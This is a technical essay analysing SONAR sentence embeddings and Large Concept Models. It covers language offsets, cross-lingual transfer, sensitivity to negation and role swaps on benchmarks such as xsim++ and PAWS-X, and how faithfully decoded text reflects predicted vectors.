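An informal experiment tested for the signal directly, using about 300 short English sentences and their Spanish translations, all generated by a language model. The vectors for a sentence and its translation were always closer together than those for two randomly chosen sentences, so SONAR passed the strong version of the matching test on this small sample.

The experimenter then plotted the vectors along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The first component reflected something other than language, but the second cleanly separated English from Spanish. The differences between English vectors and their Spanish counterparts had nearly the same direction and length. Adding the average difference to an English vector produced a vector almost identical to that of the Spanish translation. These results nearly match the fixed-offset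 model.

The offset between languages can be the second-largest source of variation, despite being small, because it lies along one direction while meaning varies in hundreds. If δ were 30% as long as the typical distance between unrelated sentences, language would account for about 4% of the total variance in a half-English, half-Spanish sample. That could easily be more than the variance along all but one of the directions of meaning.

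Adding the offset had no effect on the decoded text. This is not very surprising, because the shifted vector is roughly the same as the Spanish translation's vector, and SONAR's decoder can handle Spanish vectors. The last stage of the decoder's training, on points between the vectors of translations, should also have taught it to ignore such shifts. The language can therefore be read from the vector, but the decoder apparently doesn't use it, so someone who audited only the decoded text wouldn't see that the vector contains it.

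The experimenter reported no distances or probe accuracies and tested only two related languages with the same script. They also cautioned that the offset might reflect something merely correlated with language, such as a difference in how the language model writes English and Spanish.

The offset may also come partly from the language label that SONAR's encoder, unlike the LCM predictor, receives at the start of each text. One could test this by encoding strings that are the same in English and Spanish, such as names and numbers, once with each language's label. If the offset still appeared, the label would be enough to produce it.

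A broader test would also take little effort. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) trained nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers to identify the language of vectors from LaBSE, another multilingual sentence encoder. The nearest-neighbour classifier used 200 reference sentences in each of 204 languages. Nobody seems to have published comparable accuracies for SONAR.

### How far apart translations lie

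Musacchio and colleagues measured the distance between translations in many more languages before training Mimir, their multilingual LCM. They took the first 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 37 languages from a collection called WikiMatrix and computed the average cosine similarity between the SONAR vectors of the English sentence and its counterpart. The average was below 0.90 for every language, and the mean over all 37 was 0.78. Some of the results:

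| Language | Average cosine similarity to English |
|---|---|
| Greek | 0.870 |
| Dutch | 0.866 |
| French | 0.865 |
| Spanish | 0.863 |
| German | 0.764 |
| Hindi | 0.762 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.670 |
| Japanese | 0.603 |
| Georgian | 0.548 |
| Marathi | 0.489 |

A similarity of 0.863 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees, and 0.489 to about 61 degrees. Musacchio and colleagues conclude that SONAR isn't perfectly aligned across languages, and that an LCM trained only on English vectors may become biased towards English.

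These figures probably overstate the effect of language. WikiMatrix pairs come from a program that searched Wikipedia editions for matching sentences, so some are only approximate translations, and any difference in meaning lowers the similarity. The variation between related languages suggests that these mismatches affect the scores. German scores 0.10 below Dutch, and Marathi scores 0.27 below Hindi, although they share a script. Marathi's lower score may reflect poorer translations, SONAR being worse at Marathi, or both.

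There is also no baseline of English sentences paired with English paraphrases. If such paraphrases averaged 0.86, the Spanish result would give no evidence of a language effect, because the translations would be no further from the original sentences than paraphrases are. The drop to 0.49 for Marathi is harder to dismiss, but without a baseline and human-checked translations, we can't tell how much of it comes from language.

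The same pairs could give a better measure. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two vectors in pair i, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The share of the squared difference that comes from a constant offset is

$$R=\frac{\|\bar d\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|d_i\|^2}.$$

R is 1 if all the differences are identical and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. Mistranslations lower R, but they should have little effect on d̄, since their errors mostly cancel. A large d̄ would therefore be evidence of a language offset even in noisy data, as long as the two sides of the pairs don't differ systematically in some other way, such as length.

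### Transfer from one language to others

Janeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort French sentences into topics such as politics, health and travel. They applied it unchanged to 199 other languages and divided its accuracy in each by its accuracy in French. The ratios below are averages over all 199 languages and over the 80 that every encoder in the comparison supports.

| Encoder | All languages | 80 shared languages |
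|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 80.58% | 91.99% |
| MEXMA | 78.38% | 95.56% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 84.76% | 95.47% |
| SONAR | 92.34% | 96.22% |
| OmniSONAR | 99.41% | 100.75% |

The percentages are relative to French, so 100.75% means that the classifier did slightly better on the other languages than on French, the language it was trained on. SONAR's two averages imply that the classifier retained about 90% of its French performance on languages outside the shared set. Many of those languages have little training data, so the drop may come from poor encoding of the content rather than from a language signal.

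A topic classifier can transfer well between languages even if the vectors still reveal the language. If moving from French to another language shifts the vectors by δ, every score of a linear classifier with weights w changes by w·δ. When w is at right angles to δ, this change is zero, so the classifier transfers perfectly even though another classifier could identify the language every time. Topic is also a coarse property, so a vector can lose many details and still indicate the same topic.

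Multilingual-e5-large, one of the encoders in the table, transfers almost as well as SONAR on the shared languages, but *LANGSAE EDITING* found that it strongly favours results in the language of the query. The test collection had 488 passages, each in ten languages. Among the 20 passages closest to each Chinese query, an average of 17.0 were incorrect passages in Chinese and only 0.4 were incorrect passages in the other nine languages. A Chinese passage about something else often ranked above a correct passage in French.

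### Removing language directions

Researchers have tried for years to remove language signals from multilingual encoders, mostly to improve search and transfer. The simplest method is to subtract each language's average vector. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) reports that this makes BERT-type encoders fairly neutral, but it requires knowing each text's language in advance. The averages also gave good estimates of how similar two languages are, so in those encoders they at least partly follow language families. In *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020), Zhao, Eger and colleagues tested 19 languages and got more consistent gains from removing each language's mean and variance than from re-aligning its vectors with those of another language.

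Yang and colleagues instead removed the main directions that sentences in a language share, which they computed from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences per language. They tested this on retrieving answers to questions in 11 languages, scored from 0 to 100. For a model trained on questions paired only with answers in the same language, removing one direction raised the score from 23.3 to 45.2. For a model trained on pairs in different languages, removing one direction lowered the score from 62.6 to 59.5, and removing four lowered it to 56.5. They suspect that when a model aligns languages well, the main directions hold meaning as well as language. SONAR was also trained on translations, so removing its main directions could easily damage the propositions its vectors encode.

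*Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) looks for language directions across all the languages together, because examining each language separately can't distinguish a direction that encodes French from one that encodes the topic of the French sample. *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint* (2024) uses further training to separate language from meaning in vectors from three encoders, including LASER, an older encoder related to SONAR.

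*LANGSAE EDITING* trained a sparse autoencoder for multilingual-e5-large and switched off the learned features that were active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts. This raised the average search score on the ten-language collection from 0.536 to 0.653, where 1 is perfect. Passing the vectors through the autoencoder without switching anything off gave only 0.541. The score for Chinese queries rose from 0.340 to 0.695, but the score for Russian queries rose only from 0.274 to 0.277.

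But a language signal can be easy to read and still do little harm. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) studied MetaCLIP-2, which places captions and images in a shared space. A linear classifier identified which of 13 languages a caption was in 99.8% of the time. Erasing the linearly readable signal cut that accuracy to 3–5%, no better than guessing, but changed success at matching captions to images by at most 1.5 percentage points. Removing 12 random directions had about the same effect on matching.

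By contrast, averaging the vectors of one caption in six languages raised retrieval from 78.1% to 95.5%. Most of the difficulty in matching individual captions therefore came from something other than the removable language signal, perhaps differences in translation or encoder errors. In SONAR too, a fixed offset may explain only part of the distances that Musacchio and colleagues measured.

### Speech and text

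SONAR also accepts speech. Duquenne and colleagues trained separate speech encoders to reproduce the text encoder's vector for a recording's transcript. The transcript is the same whoever reads it aloud, so this training penalises any trace of the speaker's voice or tone. But the transcript is in the language of the recording, and its vector includes that language's offset, so the speech encoder learns to reproduce the offset too.

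*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* compared speech and text across SONAR's layers in 30 languages. At the 14th of 24 layers, written sentences already grouped mainly by meaning, while recordings still grouped by language or language family. Speech and text became most alike at the last step, when SONAR combines the sequence into a single vector. For most languages, a written sentence's final vector was more similar to that of its recording than to that of any of its translations. Language therefore affects the vector more than medium does, as one would expect from training on same-language transcripts.

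SVCCA, the similarity measure in that study, can't detect a constant offset between two sets of vectors. It finds the linear transformations that make the sets correlate best, and adding the same vector to every member of one set doesn't change the correlations. If every speech vector were the matching text vector plus a fixed shift, SVCCA would give a perfect score of 1, although a probe could tell speech from text every time. The study is good evidence that speech and text vectors share structure, but it doesn't show that the medium can't be recovered from them.

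The decoding results suggest a small gap between speech and text vectors. SONAR's decoder had never received a speech vector in training, yet it translated speech from 36 languages into English with an average BLEU of 25.3, compared with 24.5 for OpenAI's Whisper v2, which was trained on speech translation. Speech vectors preserve topics better than details, however. When SONAR searched for the English text matching a French recording, its error rate was 0% among ordinary candidates but 12.3% when altered near-copies were added. For written French, the error rate with near-copies was 4.8% on a closely related test set. Some of this difference may come from misheard names and numbers, and those mistakes could themselves reveal that the source was speech.

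### Whether the predictor uses the language

Even if the decoder ignores the offset, it may still affect the predictor. Meta trained its predictor only on English vectors, so the predictor never learned to use or ignore other offsets, such as the one a Spanish document adds to every input vector.

The shift evidently isn't ruinous. In Meta's test of multilingual news summaries, the 7B model scored over 20 on ROUGE-L in several languages with little training data, including Burmese, Hausa and Welsh. But the shift may still reduce quality. In a six-language comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the model scored 23.5 on English and averaged 20.2 overall, so it averaged about 19.5 on the other five languages. Llama averaged the same on those five, so the LCM's small overall lead came entirely from English. ROUGE-L depends heavily on how a language divides text into words, so the gap between English and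 the rest may have little to do with the vectors.

Janeiro and colleagues report similar transfer with OmniSONAR. Their model Spectrum was trained only on English text, but it correctly answered 61% of multiple-choice questions about passages in many languages and labelled the topics of recordings with 89% accuracy. Spectrum takes vectors from a different encoder and outputs tokens, so these results don't show how Meta's predictor treats SONAR's offset.

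Mimir allows a more direct comparison. Musacchio and colleagues pretrained it, then tuned it to follow instructions in four ways, using either multilingual or English data, with or without training examples from the two test tasks. The ROUGE-L scores are averages across languages.

| Instruction data | Question answering (MLQA) | News summaries (XL-Sum) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, with task examples | 27.31 | 14.03 |
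| English only, with task examples | 26.67 | 13.52 |
| Multilingual, without task examples | 15.76 | 9.66 |
| English only, without task examples | 13.77 | 8.56 |

Multilingual tuning improves scores by 0.5 to 2.0 points in every case, while task examples improve them by 4 to 13 points. English tuning seems to carry over well to other languages, especially when the model has been trained on the task.

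This comparison can't isolate the effect of the language signal, because all four versions, even the "English-only" ones, were pretrained on the same multilingual data, in which 55% of the sentences were not English. Testing the worry about English bias would require a Mimir pretrained only on English, which Musacchio and colleagues didn't train. The amount of tuning data may also differ. English makes up 19% of the sentences in the full multilingual tuning set, so if the English-only version used only that part, it was tuned on far fewer distinct examples.

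The conversation markers add another confound. Mimir's training translates "User turn." and "Assistant turn." into the language of the conversation. If the tests did the same, the English-tuned versions received vectors that had never served as markers in their tuning. Comparing Mimir with Meta's model wouldn't help, because they differ in size and training data as well as in languages.

The training loss suggests that a multilingual predictor does use the language. Mimir learns to match the vector of the next sentence, which in an ordinary document is in the same language as the context. Under the fixed-offset model, the target includes that language's offset d_l. If a share p_l of the training sentences is in language l, a predictor that ignores language can do no better on this part of the target than to output the average offset d̄. Its loss is then higher by

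$$\sum_l p_l\,\|d_l-\bar d\|^2,$$

which is zero only if all languages have the same offset. Training therefore rewards the predictor for recognising the language of the context and reproducing its offset, even though the decoder gets its output language from a separate label.

Mimir's public release makes it possible to test this by adding the average difference between English and Spanish vectors to each vector of a Spanish document, then comparing the predictions before and after. If the predicted vector moves only by the same offset, the predictor preserves the language information without changing the content. If the decoded sentence expresses a different proposition, the source language has influenced the content.

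## Whether the vector separates sentences that share words but differ in meaning

SONAR's vectors record a sentence's length, its wording and probably its source language. The best evidence that they also capture its meaning comes from translation. Duquenne and colleagues rated SONAR's translations with COMET, a trained model whose scores match human judgments more closely than BLEU's do. SONAR's decoder, which works from a single vector per sentence, averaged 85.9 when translating from 89 languages into English. NLLB 1B, whose decoder can use a separate vector for every source token, averaged 86.5. In the other direction, SONAR scored 84.2 and NLLB 1B scored 85.2. A decoder probably could not translate this well from a vector that recorded only the topic and some of the words.

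Serious errors can still have little effect on an average if they are rare. Suppose reversing the meaning of a sentence lowers a translation's COMET score by 20 points, and SONAR's translations otherwise match NLLB's. Reversals in 3% of sentences would then explain the whole 0.6-point gap. If one sentence in ten contains a negation, SONAR could be losing almost a third of negations. The real figure is probably much lower, but measuring it requires sentences that differ in little besides their meaning.

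### Translations and paraphrases lie close together

*MEXMA* (Janeiro, Piwowarski and colleagues, 2024) examined SONAR's token vectors just before the encoder averages them. It took three tokens from each of 250 English sentences and found each token's five nearest neighbours in a test set containing the same sentences in 81 languages. For SONAR, 99.67% of these neighbours were the matching token in a translation of the same sentence, and only 0.13% were the same token in a different English sentence. For XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model without translation training, 63.89% were the same token in a different sentence in the same language. SONAR's token vectors therefore depend much more on what a word contributes to its sentence than on its spelling. The test is easy in one respect, because each sentence had 80 translations that could supply the five neighbours and no near-copies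 with a different meaning.

SONAR also places paraphrases close together. *SPARTA* found that SONAR groups them about as well as CLIP, an encoder trained to match captions with images, though the grouping weakened as sentences got longer.

These groups came from queries about different pictures. A query about the spoon a girl is using for her dessert is compared with queries about unrelated scenes, so the topic alone may be enough to group it with its paraphrases. The results are good evidence of invariance to paraphrasing, but they show little about how sensitive the vector is to small changes in meaning.

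### How xsim++ builds its decoys

The xsim++ test measures sensitivity by adding altered copies of the right answer to the candidates in a translation search. Chen and colleagues generated the copies with programs that make three kinds of change. The first replaces names with random names from a large collection of text. The second changes dates, percentages and other numbers. They call the third "causality alternation", though it mostly has little to do with causes. It replaces adjectives with their opposites, adds or removes words such as "not", or strengthens a claim by turning "may" into "will".

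Suppose the French sentence says that inspectors from Lisbon found 12 cracks but the bridge was safe. The right answer is "Inspectors from Lisbon found 12 cracks, but the bridge was safe." The table shows an invented decoy of each of the three kinds. It also shows how many decoys of each kind there are in the version of the test that SONAR's developers used, which has 1,012 original sentences.

| Change | Decoy | Decoys in the test | Share |
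|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Inspectors from **Toronto** found 12 cracks, but the bridge was safe. | 38,855 | 88% |
| Number | Inspectors from Lisbon found **47** cracks, but the bridge was safe. | 3,262 | 7% |
| "Causality" | Inspectors from Lisbon found 12 cracks, but the bridge was **not** safe. | 1,916 | 4% |

Some decoys are easier than these. One of Chen and colleagues' examples changes much of the sentence's content by replacing "Charles" with "M. Smith" and "the British Royal Family" with "The University". None of the three kinds of decoy swaps who did what to whom, turns "all" into "some", or moves a negation from one clause to another.

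Passing the test doesn't require a change in meaning to move the vector far. Let x be the vector of the French sentence, y that of its English translation and y + d that of the decoy. Then

$$\|x-(y+d)\|^2-\|x-y\|^2=\|d\|^2-2\,d\cdot(x-y).$$

The right answer wins when this is positive, which happens when the gap between the translations, x − y, extends less than half the length of d in the direction of d. Suppose the gap has length 1 and points in a random direction in 1,024 dimensions. Its extent in any given direction is then typically about 1/32. A decoy only an eighth as far from the right answer as the French sentence is would lose 98% of the time. (The actual test uses cosine similarity, which gives the same ranking if the vectors have equal length.)

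An encoder could therefore do well on xsim++ even if adding "not" barely moved the vector. It could also do well on xsim++ but fail the harder test of placing "Ana warned Ben" closer to its passive, "Ben was warned by Ana", than to the swapped version, "Ben warned Ana". The right answer in xsim++ is a direct translation, which usually keeps much of the sentence's structure, whereas the passive changes the wording a lot.

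### What the error rates average over

Duquenne and colleagues tested SONAR against two older encoders, on all 200 languages and on the 98 that all three support.

| Encoder | Error over 200 languages | Error over 98 shared languages |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| LaBSE | 36.1% | 15.4% |
| LASER3 | 36.4% | 27.5% |

The 98-language column is the fairer comparison, since the longer list includes many languages that LaBSE, which covers only 109, was not trained on. In the OmniSONAR paper, Janeiro and colleagues report that the model's error rate of 6.1% rises only to 6.4% when the encoder is not given the input language. OmniSONAR's training included similar decoys, such as a negated version of "It was carrying a special mission unit".

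SONAR's error rate varies widely by language. It is 4.8% for French, 6.5% for Russian, 7.1% for Swahili and 7.9% for Spanish, so it must be far above the 15.2% average for some other languages. The error rate also depends on the number of decoys per sentence, which averages about 43. If each decoy independently had just under a 0.4% chance of beating the right answer, the error rate would be about 15%, so the 15.2% average doesn't mean that SONAR misses 15% of changes in meaning.

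Names make up 88% of the decoys, so the total error rate could stay low even if the encoder handled negation badly. The SONAR paper gives only the total, although the xsim++ software can report errors by type. For French, the total means that at most 4.8% of the sentences can have been matched to a "causality" decoy. But only a minority of the original sentences may have had such a decoy. If a third did, the upper limit for that third would be about 14%. The same calculation on the 200-language average gives 46%, which rules out very little.

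Chen and colleagues break down by type of change only how often the test correctly predicts which of two encoders will find better training data. With only name changes, the test was right for 65% of encoder pairs, compared with 63% for "causality" changes, 61% for number changes and 72% for the full test. The full test's higher accuracy suggests that the encoders that handle names best aren't always the ones that handle negation best, though part of the gain may come from having more decoys. These percentages don't show which changes an encoder most often misses, and they come from LASER and LaBSE, not SONAR.

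### Swapped roles

PAWS-X is a benchmark of sentence pairs like "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". The sentences in each pair share most of their words, often because someone swapped two words or phrases. Human annotators judged whether the two sentences mean the same thing. Janeiro and colleagues report SONAR's results on PAWS-X in the MEXMA paper.

The test ranks all the pairs from closest to farthest by the distance between their two vectors. For each true paraphrase, it calculates the percentage of pairs from the top of the ranking down to that one that are true paraphrases. The score is the average of these percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores a little under 50 because slightly fewer than half of the pairs are paraphrases.

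| Encoder | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 75.05 | 71.36 | 65.35 |
| MEXMA | 73.18 | 71.07 | 63.68 |
| DAP | 55.30 | 55.57 | 56.20 |
| LaBSE | 54.07 | 54.63 | 54.26 |

SONAR is clearly sensitive to these changes, while LaBSE does only slightly better than chance. This is probably for the same reason that OmniSONAR gains from its decoder loss. During training, SONAR and MEXMA both have to produce words of a translation from the sentence vector, so they make errors if the vector leaves out who bit whom. LaBSE and DAP don't train their sentence vectors this way.

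A more controlled experiment in the MEXMA paper supports this explanation, though it used xsim++ rather than PAWS-X. Janeiro and colleagues trained an encoder only to bring translations together and push other sentences apart. It picked the wrong translation in 0.13% of ordinary searches and in 33.3% of xsim++ searches, which add decoys. When they also trained the sentence vector to help restore hidden words, the error rate with decoys fell to 12.8% and the ordinary rate stayed the same.

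This is the best available evidence that SONAR's distances reflect who did what to whom, but it has limits. A score of 75 still means that many pairs are ranked in the wrong order. SONAR's vectors also encode word order itself, so if the PAWS-X rewordings that preserve meaning change word order less than those that change meaning, an encoder could score well by measuring only the change in order. A baseline that did this would show how much it matters. The ranking also compares pairs built from different sentences, so it doesn't show how often a sentence is closer to its own paraphrase than to its role-swapped version.

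SONAR loses its advantage when the standard for equivalence is looser. On a set of duplicate questions, which may be worded quite differently, it scored 77.08 and LaBSE scored 89.26. On pairs of news sentences from MRPC, a classifier trained on SONAR's vectors identified paraphrases with 69% accuracy, compared with 75% for LaBSE and about 66% for always answering "paraphrase". MRPC's annotators accepted pairs as paraphrases even when they differed in minor details. SONAR's vectors may preserve such details so strongly that two sentences most people would call equivalent end up fairly far apart. That would help with translation but make it harder to group sentences by their main point.

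### Negation, quantifiers and scope

XNLI, another benchmark in the MEXMA paper, contains sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. The pairs are again ranked by how close their vectors are, and entailed pairs should rank above contradictory ones. A random ranking would score about 50. SONAR scored 60.06 in English and 61.34 in French, so closeness in its space is a poor guide to whether two sentences are consistent. LaBSE did better, at 65.92 and 66.48.

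The low score doesn't necessarily mean that SONAR handles negation badly. "The bridge closed on Monday after an inspection" entails "The bridge closed", but the second sentence contains much less information, so an encoder that records details should place them some distance apart. Many of the contradictions also change a fact without using negation. Distances between XNLI sentences therefore reflect several kinds of difference, and XNLI can't be used to measure how much of the distance comes from "not".

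A high score on a test of this kind would be ambiguous too. *What you can cram into a single vector* mentions an earlier finding that a program that only checked for explicit negation words did well on SICK, another set of sentence pairs for judging entailment. An encoder could also record that a sentence contains "not" without recording what the "not" applies to, which linguists call its scope. "The bridge closed but the tunnel did not" and "The tunnel closed but the bridge did not" contain the same words, but they disagree about both structures.

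*The Sound of Absence* (2026) tests negation scope directly, but on CLAP and WAVE-7B, two encoders that place text and sound recordings in a shared space for sound search. It compares a negated query with its affirmative version, a paraphrase, a version that names a different sound, and a version that attaches the negation to a different sound. For both encoders, the affirmative version was at least as close to the negated query as the paraphrase was. In WAVE-7B, switching between affirmative and negative changed the vector only 12% as much as naming a different sound did.

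Moving the negation to another sound had even less effect in WAVE-7B than in CLAP, leaving similarities of 0.90 and 0.70 respectively. CLAP's 0.70 was still higher than its similarity of 0.58 for a query naming a different sound. Search results were also affected. The match between each recording and a query correlated with its match to the negated query at 0.76 for CLAP and 0.94 for WAVE-7B, so a search for no barking would favour much the same recordings as a search for barking.

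These results may not transfer to SONAR. Audio search encoders learn to match descriptions with recordings, and people seldom describe a sound that isn't there, so their training does little to make them represent negation. SONAR's decoder has to produce the negation in another language and attach it to the right word, and each mistake raises its training loss. The PAWS-X results also show that another encoder can be a poor guide to SONAR, which scored 21 points higher than LaBSE in English.

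Negation may still have only a modest effect on SONAR's distances, because SONAR gives every token vector equal weight in the average. If adding "not" to a 20-token sentence inserted one token vector and left the others unchanged, the new vector would have a weight of only 1/21. The encoder's 24 layers can spread the effect to the verb and the rest of the sentence, but the training loss only requires the decoder to be able to detect the negation, not that the negated sentence be far from the affirmative one.

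Quantifiers raise the same problem as scope. The number decoys in xsim++ change "12" to "47", but neither these decoys nor PAWS-X isolates the difference between "all", "some" and "no". A good test pair would use the same words in both sentences, as in "All the cables and some of the bolts cracked" and "Some of the cables and all the bolts cracked". Word counts can't separate these sentences, so an encoder has to record which quantifier goes with which noun. The test should also include a paraphrase of each sentence, to show whether swapping the quantifiers moves the vector more than rewording that keeps the meaning.

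### Too close to tell apart, or not there at all

When a similarity measure fails to separate two sentences, their vectors may differ by too little for that measure, or they may not encode the difference at all. Suppose "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" have vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. Most search programs would treat them as near-duplicates, but the vectors are still 0.14 apart. If negation shifts sentence vectors in a consistent direction, a linear probe or a decoder could easily detect the difference.

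Decoding both vectors distinguishes the two failures, as it would for sentences that differ only in the weekday. If the decoder writes "not" only for the second sentence across many such pairs, the vectors must contain the distinction. The pairs should include negations that are surprising in context, such as "The bridge collapsed, but it is not closed". The test also needs to check which clause the "not" appears in. If the decoder restored the word but put it in the wrong clause, that would show that the vector records the presence of negation but loses its scope.

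SONAR's translation and reconstruction scores make it likely that decoding usually preserves "not", because its English reconstructions change only one or two words in a typical sentence. Researchers could measure this directly by counting how often negations, quantifiers and roles are decoded correctly across a large set of sentence pairs. With almost no extra work, they could also compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which would show how much of the information in the vectors cosine similarity misses.

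A vector may still hold information that the decoder fails to recover. While extending OmniSONAR to new languages, Janeiro and colleagues tried leaving out the loss that keeps new vectors close to the old encoder's. On a standard test set, searches with xsim++ decoys worked as well as before, with an error rate of 5.5% compared with 5.6%. But the quality of the decoded translations, measured by overlap with a reference, fell from 56.0 to 31.0. The vectors still distinguished the right translation from its near-copies, but they had moved away from the region that the existing decoder could decode accurately. A newly trained decoder or probe might therefore recover distinctions that the old decoder misses.

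The same complication affects their conclusion that a vector can lie near the right translation after losing details needed to write a fluent sentence. They based this on encoders trained on more and more unrelated language families, for which decoding got worse sooner than searching did. The conclusion is plausible, but they decoded all the vectors with the older model's decoder, so a mismatch between the vectors and the decoder may explain part of the decline. Training a new decoder for each encoder would show how much detail the vectors had lost.

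## Whether decoded text reports what a predicted vector contains

A researcher can test whether SONAR encodes negation by encoding "The bridge is not safe", decoding the vector and checking for the "not". This test doesn't work for the vectors that an LCM predicts, because they have no original sentence to compare with the decoded one. The LCM outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder turns it into text even if no sentence has that vector.

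Usually no sentence encodes to exactly the predicted vector. As Barrault and colleagues point out, there are only finitely many strings of up to 200 characters, so the vectors of real sentences are separate points. The predictor can output any vector between them. Many different predicted vectors must therefore decode to the same sentence, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which one the predictor produced. How much this matters depends on how far apart those vectors are and whether their differences affect later predictions.

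A predicted vector can also stand for several sentences at once, as the regression LCM's averages do. SONAR-LLM can end up in a similar position by another route. Dragunov and colleagues train it to output a vector from which the frozen decoder gives the real next sentence a high probability. Suppose half the training texts about a cracked bridge continue with "Repairs will take six weeks" (s₁) and half with "Traffic jams followed" (s₂). The average loss for a vector v is

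$$-\tfrac12\log p(s_1\mid v)-\tfrac12\log p(s_2\mid v),$$

which is lowest when the decoder gives each sentence a probability of ½, if some vector achieves that. The decoded text would be one of the two sentences, with no sign that the vector supported the other equally well.

### How much noise the text survives

Barrault and colleagues measured how easily a change in a vector spoils its text. They start from a real piece of text w with vector x, rescale the vector, mix it with Gaussian noise ε (independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1) and decode the result:

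$$x_{\alpha,\varepsilon}=N^{-1}\!\big(\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,N(x)+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon\big),\qquad w_{\alpha,\varepsilon}=D(x_{\alpha,\varepsilon})$$

D is the decoder. N is the predictor's own rescaling, which divides by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of a coordinate's values), and N⁻¹ undoes it. Fragility is the average similarity between the original and the decoded text, with the sign reversed:

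$$\text{fragility}(w)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\big[\text{score}(w,\,w_{\alpha,\varepsilon})\big]$$

The average covers all noise levels α from 0 to 1. The score is either BLEU or the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings from mGTE, an encoder unrelated to SONAR. If a perfect match scores 1, a text that still matched perfectly at every noise level would have a fragility of −1. Higher values mean the text is more fragile.

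At α = 0.1, the formula multiplies the rescaled vector by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 and the noise by √0.1 ≈ 0.316. A coordinate of 0.80 with noise of −1.20 becomes 0.949 × 0.80 − 0.316 × 1.20 ≈ 0.38, less than half its original value. The vector as a whole changes less. If the coordinates were normally distributed, dividing by the interquartile range would give them a variance of about 0.55, and the noisy vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with the original. Under the same assumption, the noise would outweigh the signal once α exceeded about 0.36. Much of the fragility score therefore reflects vectors that are mostly noise, and the results at low α are more relevant to small prediction errors.

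The team applied this to 50 million random text fragments at nine noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, as one would expect if the decoder often paraphrased before it lost the topic. This is weaker evidence that the decoded text still made the same claim, because an encoder can give "12 cracks" and "47 cracks" very similar vectors. The team doesn't report how often noise changed a number, a name or a negation.

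Longer texts were more fragile, although without noise, reconstruction scores for long sentences were only 1–2% lower. A sentence that decodes almost perfectly from its own vector may therefore still decode badly from a nearby one. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. The most fragile 5% of fragments were typically links, references, identifiers, numerical entries or text that mixed languages. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR was trained on little such text, or that its tokenizer handles it badly.

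These scores depend heavily on the decoder. The team ran the test with the standard SONAR decoder and with the one they had trained further on English sentences with noisy vectors. Both scores fell markedly more slowly with the second decoder, although the encoder was the same. Fragility therefore depends on both the vector and the decoder. A more robust decoder also has a drawback, because it returns the same sentence from a wider range of vectors, so its text shows less about where in that range the predicted vector lies.

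Results from SONAR-LLM show how much the decoder matters for numbers. Dragunov and colleagues tested whether the model could find a number hidden in a long text and reproduce it exactly. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with the decoder frozen and 41% when they trained the decoder as well. Training the decoder made no significant difference to the model's news summaries. The predictor was learning at the same time, so some of the gain may come from different predicted vectors rather than better decoding of the same ones.

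Random noise is also a poor model of a predictor's errors. If a predictor is uncertain whether repairs will last six weeks or six months, its error will lie along the direction that separates the vectors for those two sentences. Random noise has only a small component in any given direction, so it would rarely change "weeks" to "months". A much smaller error along that direction might still change text that stays the same under a lot of random noise.

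### Decoding a prediction and encoding it again

Barrault and colleagues also have a measure for predicted vectors. Let x̂ be the prediction, x the vector of the real next sentence, and r = E(D(x̂)) the vector obtained by decoding the prediction and encoding the text again. They compare the distance from x̂ to x with the round-trip distance, which is the distance from r to x. A gap between the two distances suggests that x̂ was unlike the vector of any real sentence, as with the regression LCM.

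Musacchio and colleagues report the same two distances for Mimir. The table shows results for both groups' models. The "wide noise" version is a two-tower model that Meta trained with noise levels spread more evenly over a wide range.

| Model | Test texts | Prediction to real sentence | Round-trip distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression LCM | Short stories | 0.177 | 0.237 |
| Regression LCM | English Wikipedia | 0.229 | 0.283 |
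| Two-tower LCM | Short stories | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Two-tower LCM | English Wikipedia | 0.307 | 0.297 |
| Two-tower LCM, wide noise | English Wikipedia | 0.347 | 0.303 |
| Mimir | Multilingual web text | 0.255 | 0.241 |
| Mimir | EU laws | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| Mimir | Multilingual Wikipedia | 0.298 | 0.279 |

Meta's formula squares the distance, but the published numbers are almost certainly unsquared distances. If the published 0.307 were a squared distance, the two vectors would be 0.554 apart. Qiu and colleagues measured an average length of 0.264 for SONAR vectors, and two vectors of that length can be at most 0.528 apart.

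Neither column measures how far decoding moved the prediction, because both distances are to the real next sentence. The quantity of interest is the distance from x̂ to r, and it is related to the other two by

$$\|r-x\|^2=\|r-\hat x\|^2+\|\hat x-x\|^2+2\,(r-\hat x)\cdot(\hat x-x).$$

For the regression LCM, the last term should be small on average. A perfectly trained regression model outputs the mean of the possible next vectors, so its errors average to zero, and r depends only on that output. If we drop the term and treat the average distances as typical, the figures for short stories give √(0.237² − 0.177²) ≈ 0.16. By this estimate, decoding and re-encoding moved the prediction almost as far as it was from the real sentence, so the decoded text is evidently a poor report of the regression LCM's vector.

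The two-tower figures are harder to interpret. A gap of 0.002 between the columns is compatible with r being almost equal to x̂, but also with r being far from x̂ and about as far from x as x̂ is. Decoding may plausibly remove some leftover error unrelated to the real sentence. If that error is at right angles to the difference between r and x, its length on Wikipedia is about √(0.307² − 0.297²) ≈ 0.08 for the ordinary version and 0.17 for the wide-noise version. The two versions' predicted vectors differ considerably in their distance from the real sentence, but their round-trip distances differ by only 0.006.

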